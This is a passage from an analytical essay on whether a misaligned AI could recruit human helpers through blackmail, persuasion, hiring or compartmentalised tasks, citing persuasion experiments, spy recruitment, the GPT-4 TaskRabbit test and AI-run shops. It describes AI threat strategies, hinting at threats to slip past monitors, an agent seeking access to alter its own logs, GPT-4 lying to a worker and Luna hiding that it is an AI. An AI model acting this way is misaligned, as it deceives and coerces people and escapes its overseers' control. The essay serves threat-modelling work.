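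Targets can also protect themselves by giving up the power to comply. Schelling's examples include time locks on bank vaults, secret ballots and universities that forbid instructors to change a grade once it is on record. He adds that rotating watchmen, or assigning them in random pairs, makes them harder to threaten or bribe. The equivalent for the administrator would be a system that requires a second person's signature before she can extend anyone's rights. This requirement deters a threat only if the threatener knows about it beforehand. An agent that learns of it after sending its message has already done some of the damage, and may carry out the threat.

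### One target or fifty

An AI could make up for a low chance of success by threatening more people, but this also makes it more likely that someone reports the threat. Suppose it threatens 50 people, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of complying. The chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. If each person also has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the threat, the chance that at least one reports it is also about 92 per cent. The chance that the AI gets a helper without any report is only about 7 per cent.

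Mass coercion therefore suits an AI that doesn't mind exposure because it needs only one quick act and can't easily lose what it gains. Even then, someone may report the threat before anyone complies. If people respond in random order and are equally likely to comply and to report, the first person to do either will report it half the time.

An agent could instead threaten one carefully chosen person, such as the administrator. If she has a 50 per cent chance of complying and a 10 per cent chance of reporting, a single message is far more likely to get secret help than the 50 messages were. Success then depends on how much leverage the agent has over her. The agent may also be unable to replace her, since random strangers can receive parcels but can't change the network's access rights.

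These figures assume that the 50 people decide independently, and real people often don't. If they work in the same office, one of them may warn the others, and a filter that catches one message may catch them all. If they have had the same training, they may respond in the same way. In the extreme case where all 50 always act alike, the AI's chance of getting at least one helper falls from 92 per cent to 5 per cent, the same as with one person, and the chance that nobody reports rises to 95 per cent.

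The 5 per cent rates are illustrative, not measured, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. The chance that all 50 people stay silent is about 61 per cent if 1 person in 100 would report, but about 1 in 70,000 if 1 in 5 would.

### What changes when an AI makes the threat

A human blackmailer has to work hard to learn about one person's life and write to that person convincingly, so he will usually choose someone with a lot to give. An AI agent can read a mailbox in minutes and write a different message to each person in a company, so it could threaten people who wouldn't be worth a human blackmailer's time. Hammond and colleagues expect AI systems to threaten people directly, for instance with private information extracted by surveillance tools, and also to threaten other AI systems that act on people's behalf. They warn that if the ability to attack computer systems grows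 faster than the ability to defend them, extortion could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. This is a forecast, but it seems hard to deny that AI would reduce the work blackmail takes.

Access to private data also makes a threat more believable. The administrator has little reason to doubt that the database agent has seen her emails, since reading staff email is part of its job, whereas an outsider would first have to get hold of them.

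Persistence matters because people often escape threats by being hard to reach. Schelling remarks that a racketeer can't sell protection to someone who is never at home. An AI agent can keep trying at any hour without getting bored, but each message it sends increases the chance that someone else will see one.

Exposure can end an AI's plan quickly. Prosecuting a human blackmailer takes months, but a company that discovers its agent threatening staff can switch it off the same afternoon, and the developer can withdraw the model from every other customer. The risk of being shut down should make an agent with a long-term goal cautious about making threats. It has much less effect on an agent that is about to be replaced anyway, which is the situation researchers set up when they test whether models will blackmail people. It has no effect if nobody looking for the agent controls the machines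 it runs on.

Hammond and colleagues argue that AI could make commitments that humans can't. For example, people can't forget things at will, but engineers might build an AI that reliably erases what it has learned, which might solve the problem of the extra copy. AI could also make threats more credible, since a commitment to punish someone is more believable when no human can cancel it. Hammond and colleagues compare this to Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", the Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

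The Soviet government built Perimeter and wanted it to be hard to stop. The database agent has no such support. The company can change the agent's instructions or restore an earlier version, and the administrator knows this. She also can't see what the agent would do tomorrow, and the agent would need help from the people it is hiding from to prove it. The ability to make binding commitments may well increase the danger from governments and criminals who deliberately have machines carry out their threats. It helps a misaligned AI much less as long as the AI has to work secretly on somebody else's computers.

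Reputation can also make a threat credible, but an AI can't rely on it. Schelling notes that people can stake their reputation on a threat only if they will face similar situations later. A company can create an agent and delete it days later, which Hammond and colleagues cite as one reason why people may not trust agents by default. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats between agents, adds that carrying out a threat makes later ones more credible, but that making threats at all discourages others from cooperating. This is a serious drawback for an AI that needs people to maintain its servers. Perhaps all copies of a model could share a reputation. If the news reported that a popular model had carried out its threats, people would take threats from its other copies more seriously. But the same reports would give the developer a strong reason to withdraw the model.

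An AI also can't make its promises believable the way a company can, because nobody can sue it for breaking them. It might get a person to make promises for it, but then the target would have to trust that person too. An AI's advantages mostly increase *h* and *q* in the inequality, because it can find damaging material and show that it has it, but they do much less to lower *r*.

Trying to avoid detection also weakens a threat. Dassanayake and colleagues suggested that a system could hint at a threat so that an automated monitor wouldn't catch it. But Schelling argues that a threat should leave as little room as possible for judgement about when it applies, because any loophole gives the threatener a way to back down. A hint leaves a lot of room for judgement. The administrator may miss it, or she may notice it and reasonably conclude that the agent hasn't committed itself to anything.

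### What the recruitment of spies suggests

Intelligence services have long experience of getting people to do risky things in secret. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Randy Burkett describes the traditional list of reasons for spying: money, ideology, compromise (which covers coercion and blackmail) and ego. Cold War security officials worried a great deal about compromise, and warned people with security clearances that affairs or homosexuality could expose them to blackmail.

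Burkett nevertheless writes that people coerced into spying "rarely make ideal agents". They tend to be angry and to do only enough to avoid punishment, and they may double-cross or attack the officer who recruited them. CIA training therefore discourages coercion. American police forces and the FBI use it, often by overlooking an informant's crimes in return for cooperation. The inequality may explain why coercion works better for them. They can carry out the threat of prosecution legally and in public, and they have some power to ensure that informants who cooperate get the leniency they were promised.

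In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with money problems, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for $50,000. He meant to do this only once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who dealt with him, now had strong leverage over him, but according to Burkett he made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB's only concern was his safety, and asked which Soviet officials might be in a position to betray him to the CIA. Ames wrote out a list of names and went on spying for nine years. One case proves little, but it is notable that a professional in this position chose to reassure Ames rather than threaten him.

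Katherine Herbig used published sources to judge the motives of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. She wrote the study, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre.

| Began spying | People | Coercion the only or main motive | Coercion a motive at all | Money the only or main motive |
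|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 5 | 7 | 30 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 0 | 2 | 47 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 0 | 2 | 25 |

Coercion was the only or main motive for about 2 per cent of the 209 people, and at least a partial motive for about 5 per cent. Money was the only or main motive for nearly half. Another quarter acted mainly from loyalty to a different country or cause.

Herbig attributes the decline of coercion to two changes. After the Berlin Wall fell, Communist governments could no longer threaten the relatives of people who had moved to the West. And as Americans became more accepting of homosexuality, the threat of revealing that someone was gay became much weaker. Both changes fit the inequality, because they reduce *h*. But they can't be the whole explanation, since coercion had already become rare among people who began spying in the 1980s, before the Wall fell.

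The figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Sixty per cent of the most recent group volunteered, so nobody had to pressure them. Only about 27 people in that group were recruits, and family or friends had recruited 40 per cent of those. If one recruit in ten were spying mainly because of coercion, a group of 27 would still include no such cases about 6 per cent of the time. Herbig also warns that judging motives from published accounts is subjective and that spies tend to justify themselves after their arrest. Coercion is an obvious excuse, which makes the low figures more convincing. But the study leaves out spies who were never caught and people who refused when threatened, so we can't use it to estimate how often threats succeed.

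It is also hard to tell from spy cases how people respond to blackmail, because recruiters choose whether to use it. If intelligence services avoid blackmail, few spies will have been blackmailed, even if most people would give in to it. The recruiters' choice is still relevant because some of their practical reasons for it would also apply to an AI. The KGB wanted Ames to keep supplying good information for years, which he could easily have stopped doing. An AI that needed people to run its servers or conceal its finances would similarly depend on their goodwill.

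The administrator only has to change one setting, which she can do just as well if she hates the agent. By the time she decides to double-cross it, the agent may already have the access it wanted.

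## Will people do what a machine tells them to do?

An AI agent may not need to threaten anyone. The database agent could instead tell the systems administrator to extend its access rights, argue for the change, or spend a week winning her trust. Psychologists and AI researchers have tested versions of all three, though none of their requests could have led to anyone losing a job.

### Milgram's experiments

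In the early 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what he called a study of learning. Each volunteer had to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake, increasing the strength each time, up to 450 volts. The other man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake, but he protested as if they hurt and eventually went silent. If the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue, and finally that he had no other choice. In the version Milgram reported in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers gave the 450-volt shock. Its switch was two steps beyond the one labelled "Danger: severe shock", according to The Psychologist, a British magazine.

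That 65 per cent comes from only one version of the experiment. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a guide from an open-science teaching network, reports that obedience ranged from 0 to 92.5 per cent across Milgram's variations, and cites a later analysis with an average of about 43 per cent. Nobody went to the end when two experimenters gave contradictory orders. Obedience was highest when the volunteer did a supporting job while someone else pressed the switch, which is close to the position of a human intermediary.

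Critics have long doubted that all the volunteers believed the shocks were real, since a respectable university would hardly let them electrocute a stranger. Psychologists also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought they came to see themselves as the experimenter's instruments, not as responsible for their actions. A more recent interpretation is that they obeyed mainly because they dreaded the rudeness of defying him to his face. About 11 per cent continued to the end in the variations where they could stop without confronting him, compared with about 55 per cent where they had to confront him to stop. If this interpretation is right, an AI that sends email lacks much of the experimenter's power, because the administrator can ignore a message without being rude to anyone.

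Today's ethical rules prevent researchers from repeating Milgram's full experiment, so Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, used a shorter procedure that stops at the tenth button, or 150 volts. Of their 80 Polish participants, 90 per cent pressed it. This suggests that Milgram's results weren't peculiar to his time and country. It doesn't show that people have become more obedient since the 1960s, because some people who press the tenth button would refuse to press the twentieth.

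### Robots in charge

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, put a robot in the experimenter's role. According to the news service Science in Poland, the experiment was limited to ten shock buttons and 150 volts. Reporterzy.info's *Milgram Experiment 2023. AI Can Encourage Violence* reports that 40 people took part in two groups, one instructed by a robot and the other by a human. In each group, 90 per cent pressed every button.

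If the groups were equal in size, 18 of the 20 people in each obeyed. With so few people, the true rate of obedience to the robot could be from about 70 to 99 per cent, so the experiment can't establish that robots have as much authority as humans. It also can't separate obedience to the robot from obedience to the university that put it there. An AI agent at work has similar backing, because the employer chose to install it.

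People may follow a machine even after they have seen it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), participants followed a guide robot in an ordinary task and were then exposed to artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot's directions in the apparent emergency, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. In further trials, only mistakes during the emergency itself made people less willing to follow. Even then, some went towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

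The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several explanations that the researchers considered: participants may have guessed that there was no fire, wanted to be polite, or thought that they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The last explanation is hard to rule out in any laboratory, because participants have mostly agreed to follow instructions. But employees also spend much of the day following instructions whose purpose they haven't checked. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can also affect the people who are supposed to approve an AI's actions.

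### From the laboratory to a crime

Laboratory obedience is a poor guide to whether people would carry out acts with serious consequences for themselves. Milgram's volunteers were visibly distressed, but they did not expect to lose their jobs or go to prison. They believed they were helping a legitimate scientific project, and they had an expert beside them who would take responsibility if anything went wrong. They also had to decide on the spot, whereas an administrator asked to sabotage her employer can wait, ask a colleague, or call the police.

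The experiments are more informative about requests that seem legitimate. If people will hurt a stranger because an authority treats it as normal, they will probably also change a setting when a request in a company system looks routine. An AI agent doesn't need much authority of its own, since it could falsely claim to be acting on a manager's authority.

Nobody has run an experiment in which a machine orders people to commit a serious crime, and no ethics committee would allow one. Outside experiments, some people have acted on a chatbot's instructions, but we can't estimate how often people comply because we don't know how many others ignored similar instructions.

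### Persuading people to give money away

Most research on AI persuasion measures what people say they believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also measured what they did with money. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

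| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift towards the persuader's view, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | about 13 |

The researchers gave the humans a good chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Those who returned for coaching could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the coaching produced no clear improvement.

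The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from speed. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the persuaders, the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. An agent with no concern for the truth could take advantage of that, but only with someone willing to keep reading, and the readers here were paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

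The fourth experiment tested whether the advantage extends to action. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Of the 2,888 participants, 1,528 talked to the AI, 1,019 talked to a canvasser and 341 had an unrelated chat.

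The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the unrelated chat, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more each.

This is good evidence that an AI can get more people to do something than professionals can, at least in writing. It's weaker evidence that AI is better than a good fundraiser in person, since the canvassers had to type instead of talking face to face. The request was also easy to agree to, because Save the Children is a real charity that many people already admire, and the most anyone could lose was a pound they had just earned in the study.

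*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by many of the same researchers, provides evidence on a second kind of act, signing a petition. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, conversations with AI increased the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behaviour. An AI may therefore change many people's opinions while getting few of them to act, or get people to act without changing their opinions. This is a reason to give less weight to the much larger body of research on attitudes when judging whether an AI could recruit a human intermediary.

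### What manipulation adds

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group read cards that favoured one side of a question. A second group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone, and a third talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques. The participants then had a chance to act, often with their own bonus money. Their choices, as percentages of each group, were as follows:

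| Action | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Donate to a campaign group | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Invest a bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Ask to see a financial adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Give up a bonus for a supplement trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Ask to see a health adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |

The differences between the AI groups and the card group were large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence only for petitions and investments, and those differences were modest. The petition always matched the opinion the participant held by the end, so nobody had to act against their own view. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants didn't know that when they chose.

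The model told to manipulate people was about as successful at getting them to act as the model given only a goal. This is surprising, because an automated judge found manipulative techniques in 30 per cent of the first model's replies about public policy, compared with 9 per cent of the second's. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less success, and casting doubt on other sources of information with more. These are only correlations, and the judge was unreliable on borderline cases. Still, the results suggest that the number of manipulative messages an AI sends is a poor guide to how many people it could get to act, and that an AI could do quite well by arguing one side of a case.

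### Friendship, advice and dishonesty

The DeepMind conversations were short, whereas scammers may spend weeks gaining a victim's trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting scams, in which someone befriends a victim online and then steers them towards a fake investment. The researchers asked 22 people to message two partners every day for a week, supposedly to study how people form relationships online. One partner was a trained human and the other was an AI that claimed to be human. Both followed an agenda adapted from real scams. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

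The AI got 46 per cent of the 22 participants to install its app, and the humans got 18 per cent. Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it well over half of their messages. The difference is about ten installations to four, which could easily shrink in a larger study. One partner recommended a productivity app and the other a puzzle app, so some people may have preferred one app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and a professional swindler might have done better. The result is most useful as evidence that an AI can maintain a friendship for a week and then use it to get a small favour.

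*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites earlier controlled experiments in which an automated phone-calling system got people to disclose sensitive information at substantial rates. Such disclosures matter because a password may be all that an AI needs from someone.

People might protect themselves by noticing when an AI gives bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had participants answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an AI, and then reconsider their answers. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right later persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, no less often than the one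 that had always been right.

These questions were difficult, and people lost nothing by changing an answer they were unsure of. But feedback seems likely to matter at work too. Suppose the database agent recommends wider access to stop the nightly job from failing. If the administrator grants it and the job stops failing, she sees that the advice worked, but she gets no comparable signal about what else the agent does with the access.

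An AI's advice can also make people less honest. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) gave participants a chance to earn more by lying about the result of a die roll. Some first read advice to lie and others read advice to be honest, written by either a person or a language model. Advice to lie increased lying, whichever source it came from, but advice to be honest did not increase honesty. Telling participants whether the advice came from an AI did not change their behaviour.

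Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a request for wrongdoing, but it's still far from fraud. People told a small lie that benefited themselves, and the advice may have worked by giving them an excuse for something they were already tempted to do. An AI that wanted an employee to break a rule for the AI's benefit would also have to tempt the employee to do it.

### The case for scepticism

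The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than psychologists often think. If humans had believed whatever others told them, liars would have exploited them until nobody gained anything by listening. He therefore expects people to have evolved ways of checking whether a claim is plausible, whether the speaker is competent, and whether the speaker's interests conflict with their own. He points out that propaganda and advertising usually achieve little when they oppose what people already want. Many people also profess beliefs they never act on.

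Most of the experiments fit this view fairly well. People gave to a respected charity, signed petitions they agreed with and lied for money. None of this shows that an AI can get someone to act against an interest they can clearly see. Mercier's argument is weaker when the person can't see the conflict. Victims of romance-baiting, for example, often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars in what they think is an investment.

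Those victims do show that strangers can get people to make ruinous decisions through text messages. They don't show how often this works, because scammers contact huge numbers of people and quickly drop the unpromising ones. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations. The interviewees consistently said that junior workers build trust and then pass the victim to a senior specialist, who gets the money. Scam operations have the most experience with such requests, and they evidently consider asking for the money too difficult for beginners. The interviewees also thought this step was too important to leave to a machine.

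A second reason for scepticism is that persuasion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, the AI's average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. This should reassure us about plans that require lasting loyalty, unless the AI can keep talking to the people it needs. It is much less reassuring about plans that need only one act, such as the administrator's change of settings.

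The size of the request is a bigger obstacle to generalising from these results. Giving up 21 pence more of a bonus differs in kind from betraying an employer. The donation is legal and harms nobody, and most donors would happily tell their friends about it. A disloyal employee risks her income and has to keep a secret. Her willingness might fall gradually as she has more to lose, or collapse as soon as she recognises the request as wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold when more is at stake.

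### Which requests have evidence behind them?

The strongest evidence comes from large experiments showing that AI can get more people to agree to small, legal requests they can approve of, such as giving to charity or signing a petition. Studies with much smaller samples or artificial tasks suggest that people will install software for an AI they have befriended, follow a machine's directions in a building, or obey a robot that tells them to hurt someone. AI advice can also encourage small lies that benefit the liar.

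None of these experiments tested whether an AI could talk someone into knowingly giving up their savings, committing a serious crime or betraying an employer. Such requests could still be harmful, but the data don't show that AI can already persuade ordinary people to carry them out.

Whether the administrator agrees depends on what she thinks she is agreeing to. If she understands that the new rights would let the agent alter its own logs, the experiments give little reason to expect her to agree. If she thinks she is fixing a nightly job, the request is like a helpful colleague asking her to install an app. Her employer could test this harmlessly by having the agent ask staff for slightly more access than a task requires and counting how many say yes.

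## Can an AI hire people, or use them without their knowing the purpose?

People explain even less when they pay for an ordinary errand than when they ask a colleague for a favour. A courier, for example, doesn't ask why a parcel has to be across town by four. An AI that needs something done in the physical world may therefore have more success paying people than threatening them.

To hire someone for an errand, an AI doesn't have to make a believable threat or convince them that it will stop threatening them once they comply. A worker takes the job if the pay is worth the time and the trouble she can foresee. Refusals are also much less risky for the AI. If 49 out of 50 people turn down a job, they have only seen an advertisement, whereas 49 people who refused to give in to a threat could each show it to somebody.

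An administrator who was offered money for access would recognise the offer as a bribe and could report it. The AI would be safer offering a fair price for something that looks harmless and keeping quiet about the purpose. Customers don't normally owe couriers an explanation, but keeping quiet becomes deception when the worker would refuse if she knew the purpose and the employer is relying on her not knowing.

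### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known case of an AI hiring someone happened before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had the model hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to help it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the model didn't get the CAPTCHA solved and that the researchers did much of the work, although Vice reported that GPT-4 had succeeded by tricking a person.

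The researchers came up with the plan. In their prompt, they told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, that a service called 2Captcha would solve them for a fee, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name (Mary Brown), an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and typed back what appeared on the screen.

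The model wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker from the list and sent him instructions. He soon opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it encountered a CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot, he sent back the answer, and the site showed another puzzle.

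The worker then asked, jokingly, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told him it had a vision impairment. He solved the second puzzle, and the model gave him five stars and a 10 per cent tip. By the time it submitted his answer, the CAPTCHA had timed out, and the researcher ended the test to avoid bothering him again.

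The model seems to have come up with the lie about eyesight on its own. ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of its prompts, but the published transcript doesn't show the researchers suggesting that excuse. They had, however, already given the model a false identity to keep up. The worker knew what he was doing and was wrong only about who wanted it done. The lie may not have been necessary, since he had solved one puzzle before he asked anything and might have solved the next even if the model had admitted to being a robot.

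### A marketplace for agents

RentAHuman.ai, a website where AI agents can hire people, now provides much of what ARC Evals' researchers had to improvise. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026 after building it in a day and a half, and it soon had nearly 600,000 registered workers. heise online's *Rent a human* explains that an agent can search workers' profiles by skill or location and message someone directly, or publish a task with a budget and wait for applications. People can also post tasks.

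The registrations show how many people were curious or willing to be hired, but the evidence that anyone hired them is much weaker. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work there and earned nothing.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly listed on 20 February. The site marked 37 of them as completed but recorded a worker for only two of those. However, the site was less than three weeks old, and its records may have been incomplete. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page, as a task requested, and sent in a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

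It's also hard to tell how many of the employers were AIs. Posters used software channels for 99 of the 303 tasks and the ordinary website for the rest, but 99 is only a rough guide because people can use software channels and programs can operate websites. Some accounts do look automated, including one that posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. But the site's records described the poster as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task posted through a software channel, so workers had no reliable way of knowing whether a person or an AI was hiring them.

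A larger audit three months later produced similar results. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman.

| Listings | Number |
|---|---|
| Collected | 981 |
| Promotional posts, offers of services, or nothing for a person to do | 202 |
| Real requests for a person to do something | 779 |
| – labelled as coming from a human | 676 |
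| – labelled as coming from an agent or bot | 72 |
| – labelled "other" | 31 |

About a fifth of the listings weren't jobs, and fewer than a tenth of the rest were labelled as coming from an AI. Nobody has verified those labels, and the 72 agent listings appeared under only 20 names. Three-quarters of the agent listings were for tasks in the physical world, compared with 45 per cent of the human ones, as we would expect if agents hire people for what they can't do themselves. But YeckehZaare treats such differences as hypotheses because they come from so few posters.

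Some of the tasks were plainly dishonest. One asked for an engineer to attend job interviews under somebody else's profile. It came through the ordinary website, so a human fraudster probably wrote it. Other tasks told workers little about their purpose. An automated system posted seven that asked people to phone an organisation and report what they heard, apparently for a program to process. The purpose may have been innocent, but the callers would have had to trust that it was.

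### An event in a park

Advertising a task is easier than organising people over several weeks. In the AI Village, a project by AI Digest, several AI agents each have a computer with internet access, and they share a chat that the public can join. In 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. On 18 June, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco to hear it, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*.

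The agents wrote the story, made the slides and the sign-up form, and publicised the event on Twitter, where one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, asked for someone to run the evening. Larissa Schiavo volunteered. This is a clear case of an AI recruiting a human intermediary, one who knew the whole plan and liked it.

The agents were much worse at finding a venue. OpenAI's o3, which was in charge of the search, made up a budget, a phone and a mailing list of 93 people, and the agents spent four days looking for the list while humans told them it had never existed. In 26 days, the agents sent eight emails to venues. AI Digest's staff eventually told them to give up and pick a park, and provided someone to stream the event. Members of the public offered to make phone calls and coached the agents through CAPTCHAs.

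A second event in June 2026 used newer models but far more human help. AI Digest gave the agents $1,000 and a week of Schiavo's time. She proposed two venues, signed the rental agreement for the one they chose, bought the supplies and ran the event on site. The agents designed the programme, wrote the materials and built web pages for guests to use. More than 70 people signed up and 15 attended, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), a summary that was written by another AI and warns that it may contain errors.

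The small audiences are weak evidence of how well an AI could recruit people for something else. Both groups of agents worked in public and had no reason to conceal anything, and part of the attraction was having AIs as hosts.

### Shops with an AI manager

The startup Andon Labs has gone further by letting agents manage paid staff. Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 under Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Moneywise and The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) together give a fairly full account of who does what.

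| Matter | Luna | People at Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Chose the brand, stock, prices and hours | Signed the lease and provided $100,000 and a card |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed by phone and made offers | Became the workers' legal employer and guaranteed their pay |
| Spending | Ordered the goods | Approved significant purchases |
| Dismissing a worker | Recommended it | Prompted Luna to consider it, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

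The dismissed worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it until Andon Labs told it to search its memory. It also tried to hire a painter for the shopfront who turned out to be in Afghanistan. After four months the shop had lost $62,000, and one employee said she had to "boss the boss", according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

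The lead AI agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is called Mona and runs on Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers without help. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* adds that it orders too much bread on some days, misses the bakeries' deadline on others, and messages staff outside working hours.

Hiring no longer seems to be much of an obstacle. Luna made some offers after a single call of five to 15 minutes. But an agent can't sign a lease or become a legal employer, so Luna could not have hired anyone without people to do both.

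Luna also didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that saying so in the advertisement would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Luna was only trying to staff a gift shop, but a misaligned AI with something worse to hide would have the same reason to withhold facts that might put off the people it needed.

### People who don't know what they are part of

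Luna's staff know what they are working for. People can also take part in a plan unknowingly if whoever runs it divides it so that each person sees only a part that looks harmless. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, the person who receives the parcels and mixes their contents does not need to know anything about the rest of the plan. People have long used one another this way, with mixed results.

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, in Kuala Lumpur airport. He died before he reached hospital. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said that men had hired them for a television prank show and had paid them to play similar tricks on strangers in the preceding weeks. Huong went back to the airport two days later, which an assassin would be unlikely to do, and police arrested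 her there.

Malaysian prosecutors argued that the women knew what they were doing, citing security footage of them hurrying to wash their hands. In 2019 the prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah and let Huong plead guilty to a lesser offence, so no court ruled on whether either woman knew of the plan to kill. If the women were telling the truth, this kind of preparation can get someone to carry out even a murder without knowing it. But the preparation took several men a good deal of time with the women in person. Four North Korean suspects flew out of the country on the day of the killing, while the women spent two years in custody facing a possible death sentence.

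Online recruiters in Europe have needed much less preparation. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, people working for Russian intelligence have used messaging apps such as Telegram to hire strangers for vandalism, surveillance and arson. Dylan Earl, a young British man, made contact online with the Russian mercenary group Wagner, then organised an arson attack in March 2024 on a London warehouse that held goods bound for Ukraine. A court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. A Ukrainian teenager also went to prison for setting fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024, after being promised €10,000 and a used BMW.

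These recruits must have known that starting a fire in a shop was harmful, whereas the women in Kuala Lumpur said they didn't know they were doing harm. But many of the recruits had no clear idea who was paying them or what the attack was meant to achieve. Their cases are more relevant to AI than the airport case because the recruiters relied on text messages and modest sums of money, both of which an AI agent can send. The cases also show that a stranger online can get some people to commit a serious crime, which the persuasion experiments could not test. However, the cases don't show how many people ignored the same offers.

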